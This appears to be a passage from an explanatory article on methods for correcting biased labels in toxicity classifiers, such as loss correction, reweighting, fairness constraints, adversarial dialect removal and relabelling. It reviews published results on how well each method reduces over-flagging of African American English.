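During training, a filter adjusts itself to reduce its loss, a number that is high when its verdicts disagree with the labels. In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and others published a corrected loss for labels with known error rates. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, use separate error rates for each group. With FNR for the false negative rate, the corrected losses are:

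for a post labelled harmful: [(1 − FPR) × loss if harmful − FNR × loss if harmless] / (1 − FPR − FNR)

for a post labelled harmless: [(1 − FNR) × loss if harmless − FPR × loss if harmful] / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Here, "loss if harmful" is the ordinary loss the filter would have if the post were harmful. In group B, both error rates are 20%, so the corrected loss for a flagged post is 1.33 times the loss if harmful minus 0.33 times the loss if harmless. For an unflagged post, the two weights are swapped. A harmless post has a 20% chance of being flagged, and averaging the two corrected losses over that chance gives exactly the ordinary loss with the correct label. The same is true for a harmful post.

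Correcting the loss with a group's error rates works if annotators mislabel posts at random among the group's harmless posts and among its harmful ones. It fails if something in the text leads them to flag harmless posts. Suppose every post in group B with a certain spelling is harmless but labelled harmful. The corrected loss for these posts is still lowest when the filter classifies them as harmful, so it learns to flag all of them, even if the error rates are correct.

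The method is also less necessary when its assumption holds. If annotators in group B made their mistakes at random, posts that were probably harmful would still probably be labeled harmful. Given enough data, an ordinary filter with a 50% threshold would then make the right decisions. The correction would fix the filter's inflated probabilities, but it would change decisions only in groups where the two error rates differ.

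Wang and colleagues combined the corrected loss with a corrected fairness constraint and tested this method on data about income, arrests, credit and law students. They corrupted the training labels themselves, so they knew the labels' true error rates. On the income data, the gap between the model's error rates for men and women fell from 8.4 percentage points to 1.5, and accuracy rose from 76.1% to 81.2%, compared with 83.8% when training on clean labels. But on a small credit dataset, the gap grew from 2.7 points to 11.8.

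A developer usually doesn't know the error rates. Wang and colleagues also estimated them without trusted labels through confident learning, which meant training a classifier on the corrupted labels and counting how often it confidently disagreed with them. On the income data, correcting with the estimated rates reduced the gap about as much as correcting with the true rates, but accuracy was no better than without correction.

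Confident learning can detect random mistakes, because a classifier won't learn to predict them. But if annotators consistently flag one spelling by mistake, the classifier learns to flag it with confidence too, and the method misses the errors. Correcting the loss with estimated error rates can also do harm when there is little to correct. On income data with no added errors, it lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap from 0.5 points to 3.5.

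### Reweighting the examples

Another approach keeps the labels but gives some of them more influence. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness condition, such as equal rates of harm in every group. They also assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they could be, given the amount of bias. (They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Under these assumptions, the right weights restore the true labels:

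weight of a flagged post = e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

weight of an unflagged post = 1 / (1 + e^λ)

Each group has its own λ, which starts at 0, so all posts count equally at first. The developer trains a filter and checks whether it flags a group more often than average. If so, the developer lowers that group's λ, recalculates the weights and trains again, repeating these steps until the difference is small.

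Jiang and Nachum tried this on images of handwritten digits after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Their method raised accuracy on the true labels from 88.2% to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% they got by training on correct labels. But they supplied the method with the share of digits that should be labeled "2", which was 10%, and nobody can give a developer the equivalent number for toxic posts in AAE.

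The results on real data are harder to interpret. Equalising prediction rates on the COMPAS data raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%. But those errors were measured against recorded reoffending, so we can't tell whether predictions of actual behaviour got better or worse.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes a simpler version that sets the weights in one step, so that both groups have the same ratio of positive to negative labels. In the running example, a flagged post from group B would count 0.41 times as much as an unflagged one. This reduces the influence of the 180 wrong flags, but also of the 80 correct ones. It doesn't help with the misjudged spelling either, because every post with that spelling is still labeled harmful, whatever its weight.

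Reweighting can also miss the bias. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, the dataset leaves out many of a group's negative cases, and annotators mislabel many of its positive cases as negative. Together, these errors leave the group with the right proportion of positive labels, so reweighting changes nothing.

### Fairness constraints as a repair

A fairness constraint requires a filter to treat groups alike in some respect. Blum and Stangl proved that, when labels are biased, training with such a constraint can produce the most accurate classifier, although people usually expect these constraints to reduce accuracy.

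They had in mind cases such as good job candidates whom a biased manager rates as bad. For over-flagging, "good" becomes "harmless". The constraint, called equal opportunity, then requires the filter to wrongly flag the same share of harmless posts in both groups. Among the filters that meet this requirement, training picks the one that makes the fewest errors against the biased labels. It finds the best filter if:

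(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here, r is group B's share of the data, η is the share of posts that even the best filter gets wrong, and ν is the share of B's harmless posts that annotators flag. If half the posts come from B and the best filter gets 10% of posts wrong, the condition holds until annotators flag 89% of B's harmless posts. Sharma and Deshpande's *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) proves that recovery fails whenever the condition does not hold, and extends the result to cases where some posts are harder to classify than others.

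The method tolerates so much bias because random mistakes still leave a representative sample of correctly labeled harmless posts. If annotators wrongly flag B's harmless posts at random, the ones they label correctly are also a random sample, so a filter's error rate on that sample is a fair estimate of its error rate on all of B's harmless posts.

That reasoning depends on strong assumptions. Group A's labels must be correct, the same share of each group's posts must be harmful, and the best filter must be equally accurate for both groups. Annotators must also pick at random which of group B's harmless posts they wrongly flag. If they instead flag every post with a particular spelling, the posts labelled harmless contain no examples of it, so a filter that flags that spelling appears to make no mistakes. That filter already satisfies the constraint, so imposing the constraint doesn't change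 it.

Equalized odds, which also requires equal error rates on posts labeled harmful, makes the problem worse. Some of B's posts with that label are actually harmless, so a filter that correctly leaves them up appears to miss more harm in B than in A, and the constraint rules out the best filter.

Wang and colleagues show that a constraint can hurt people whose labels were correct. In the income data, they randomly flipped 30% of women's labels, in both directions, then required equal true positive rates for men and women. The false positive rate for men rose from 46.8% to 84.3%, and accuracy for men fell from 80.4% to 73.0%. Their corrected constraint is meant to prevent this, but its formula assumes that true labels affect a classifier's predictions only through the recorded labels. This assumption holds for a filter that copies its recorded labels, but not for one that has learned to be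 more accurate than they are.

### Equal flag rates can hide abuse

A simpler alternative is to require a filter to flag the same share of posts in every group. Sharma and Deshpande give conditions under which this can work, but they too assume that the groups have equal rates of harm.

Suppose instead that group B's flag rate is 26% because 28% of its posts are harmful and annotators rarely flag harmless ones. If the developer forces that rate down to match group A's 12.5%, the filter can flag only 125 of B's 1,000 posts. Even if all 125 are harmful, the filter misses 155 of the 280 harmful posts. Many readers of those posts may themselves belong to group B.

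An audit that compared only flag rates would count this as a success.

### When nobody knows the error rates

If a developer has only a rough idea of the errors, a Bayesian model can include that uncertainty. Mikhaeil and colleagues built one for undiagnosed diabetes that could also describe missed harm. Each post would have a hidden severity, which the model partly predicts from the post's features. The post is harmful if its severity is at least 0, but annotators label it harmful only if:

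severity − t − e ≥ 0

The threshold t can differ between groups, and e is a small random amount that differs between posts. The threshold might be high for annotators who read a language poorly and notice only blatant abuse.

Suppose annotators label 4% of posts in some language harmful. If we ignore e and any differences in predicted severity, the true share of harmful posts is 4% if t is 0, about 10% if t is 1, and about 24% if t is 2. The labels fit all three values equally well, so the developer has to give the model a prior, a distribution that describes which values of t are plausible. A wide prior produces a wide range of estimates. A narrower prior reduces that range, but the estimates will be wrong if the prior is centered on the wrong value of t.

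Other parameters can need priors too. In their simplified model of crime and arrests, Mikhaeil and colleagues needed strong prior knowledge of how people's characteristics relate to crime, how closely arrests follow crime and how much crime varies. The diabetes model also rules out false positives, so it can't describe over-flagging unless the developer changes it. Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest doing this by letting the threshold vary at random.

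A developer who knows even less can still use a sensitivity analysis. Annotators labelled 26% of group B's posts harmful, and the table gives the true share of harmful posts in that group for different error rates.

| False positive rate | TPR 60% | TPR 80% | TPR 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 28% | 23% |
| 10% | 32% | 23% | 19% |
| 15% | 24% | 17% | 14% |
| 20% | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| 25% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

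The range is too wide to be an estimate, but it can still inform a decision. If the TPR is 80%, group B's rate of harmful posts is higher than group A's 10% only if the FPR is below 20%. The developer can use a small labelling budget to find out whether it is.

### Removing traces of dialect

Researchers have tried other training methods directly on toxicity data. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to stop a classifier from using dialect. Their system has an encoder, which turns a tweet into numbers, a classifier, which predicts toxicity from those numbers, and an adversary, which tries to predict from them whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, they alternated between two steps. First the adversary learned to detect dialect, then the encoder and classifier learned to minimise:

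α × toxicity loss + (1 − α) × loss for letting the adversary do better than guessing

The researchers set α to 0.05, so most of the weight went to hiding the dialect. The table shows how often the classifiers flagged as offensive or abusive AAE-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled harmless or that the researchers assumed were harmless. The assumed-harmless tweets are a sample of 20,000 that nobody had labelled for toxicity.

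| Training corpus | Test tweets | Ordinary training | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Labelled harmless | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Assumed harmless | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | Labelled harmless | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Assumed harmless | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped a little on the Founta corpus, though it lowered overall accuracy by about one point. It didn't help on the Davidson corpus, where the false positive rate on AAE-aligned tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues note that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE-aligned tweets in that test set toxic, leaving only 49 that could produce false positives, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. The small test set can't be the whole explanation, because false positives didn't fall on the 20,000 other tweets either. A more likely cause is that too few AAE tweets in the training data were labelled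 acceptable.

The adversary could always detect dialect. When the researchers pushed further to remove dialect information, the classifier got much worse at detecting hate speech. They didn't report false positives for other tweets or how much abuse the classifier missed in African American English, so their results don't show whether the classifier became fairer or just more lenient.

### Filtering or relabelling the tweets

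In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several debiasing methods on the Founta corpus. In one, they trained a full model on the text of tweets together with a small model that received only each tweet's estimated dialect, then discarded the small model. Because the small model already captures what dialect alone can predict, the full model should learn less of it. In another, they kept only the third of the tweets whose labels were hardest for a model to learn, since easy examples may encourage shortcuts such as "AAE means toxic".

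They also tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite AAE-aligned tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, the researchers relabelled the original harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels, or 12%.

The table shows false positives on AAE-aligned tweets, and how often each filter flagged tweets by people who had stated their race.

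| Training method | False positives, AAE-aligned | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third of tweets | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling worked best, though it only narrowed the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 points to 3.7. Training on the hardest tweets cut false positives almost as much but left the gap at 5.3 points, because the filter flagged fewer tweets by both groups. Garg and colleagues reviewed such methods and also found them less effective than researchers had hoped.

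The relabelling was crude. GPT-3 often removed swearing along with dialect, turning "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you". The classifier used to label the rewritten tweets was trained on the original biased labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%, so around one in six may have been wrong. And because the method only changes "toxic" to "harmless", it can't correct harmful tweets that were labelled harmless.

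The false positive rates also cover only tweets that the original annotators labelled harmless. Zhou and colleagues describe the relabelling as a proof of concept and strongly warn against using it in real systems.

### Balancing the dialects

Filters can also over-flag a dialect because their training data contains too little of it. Kim and colleagues removed this problem in their image-prompt classifier by training it on equal amounts of all six varieties. Developers rarely have that much dialect data, so the researchers tested how little would be enough.

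Replacing standard English prompts with dialect ones in just 1% of the training set, or roughly 40 prompts in total, reduced the average gap in false positive rates from 11.5 percentage points to 0.1, even with ordinary training.

At 0.5%, the gap was 5.2 points. Kim and colleagues then tried group-balanced batches. A model learns from a small batch of examples at a time, and these batches contained roughly equal numbers from each combination of dialect and label, so training repeated the few dialect prompts many times. This reduced the gap to 3.0 points. Adding GroupDRO, a method that focuses training on the group with the highest loss, reduced it only to 2.9 points.

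The researchers credit the balanced batches with most of the improvement. But the gaps varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and each method had only ten runs. The fall from 5.2 to 3.0 could therefore be due to chance, and so could the tiny extra gain from GroupDRO.

The test was also easy. The harmless prompts came from captions of everyday photographs and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so a classifier could do well by recognising which source a prompt came from. With balanced data, it was right almost 100% of the time. Real posts are much harder to classify, and 40 examples of a dialect would probably help much less.

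Balancing group sizes can't correct biased labels. Groups A and B already have 1,000 posts each, and a filter trained on them still reproduces the annotators' mistakes. GroupDRO could make this worse because it gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. If one group's labels contain more errors, they will be harder to fit and the filter's loss on that group will be higher, so GroupDRO will push the filter to fit the wrong labels more closely.
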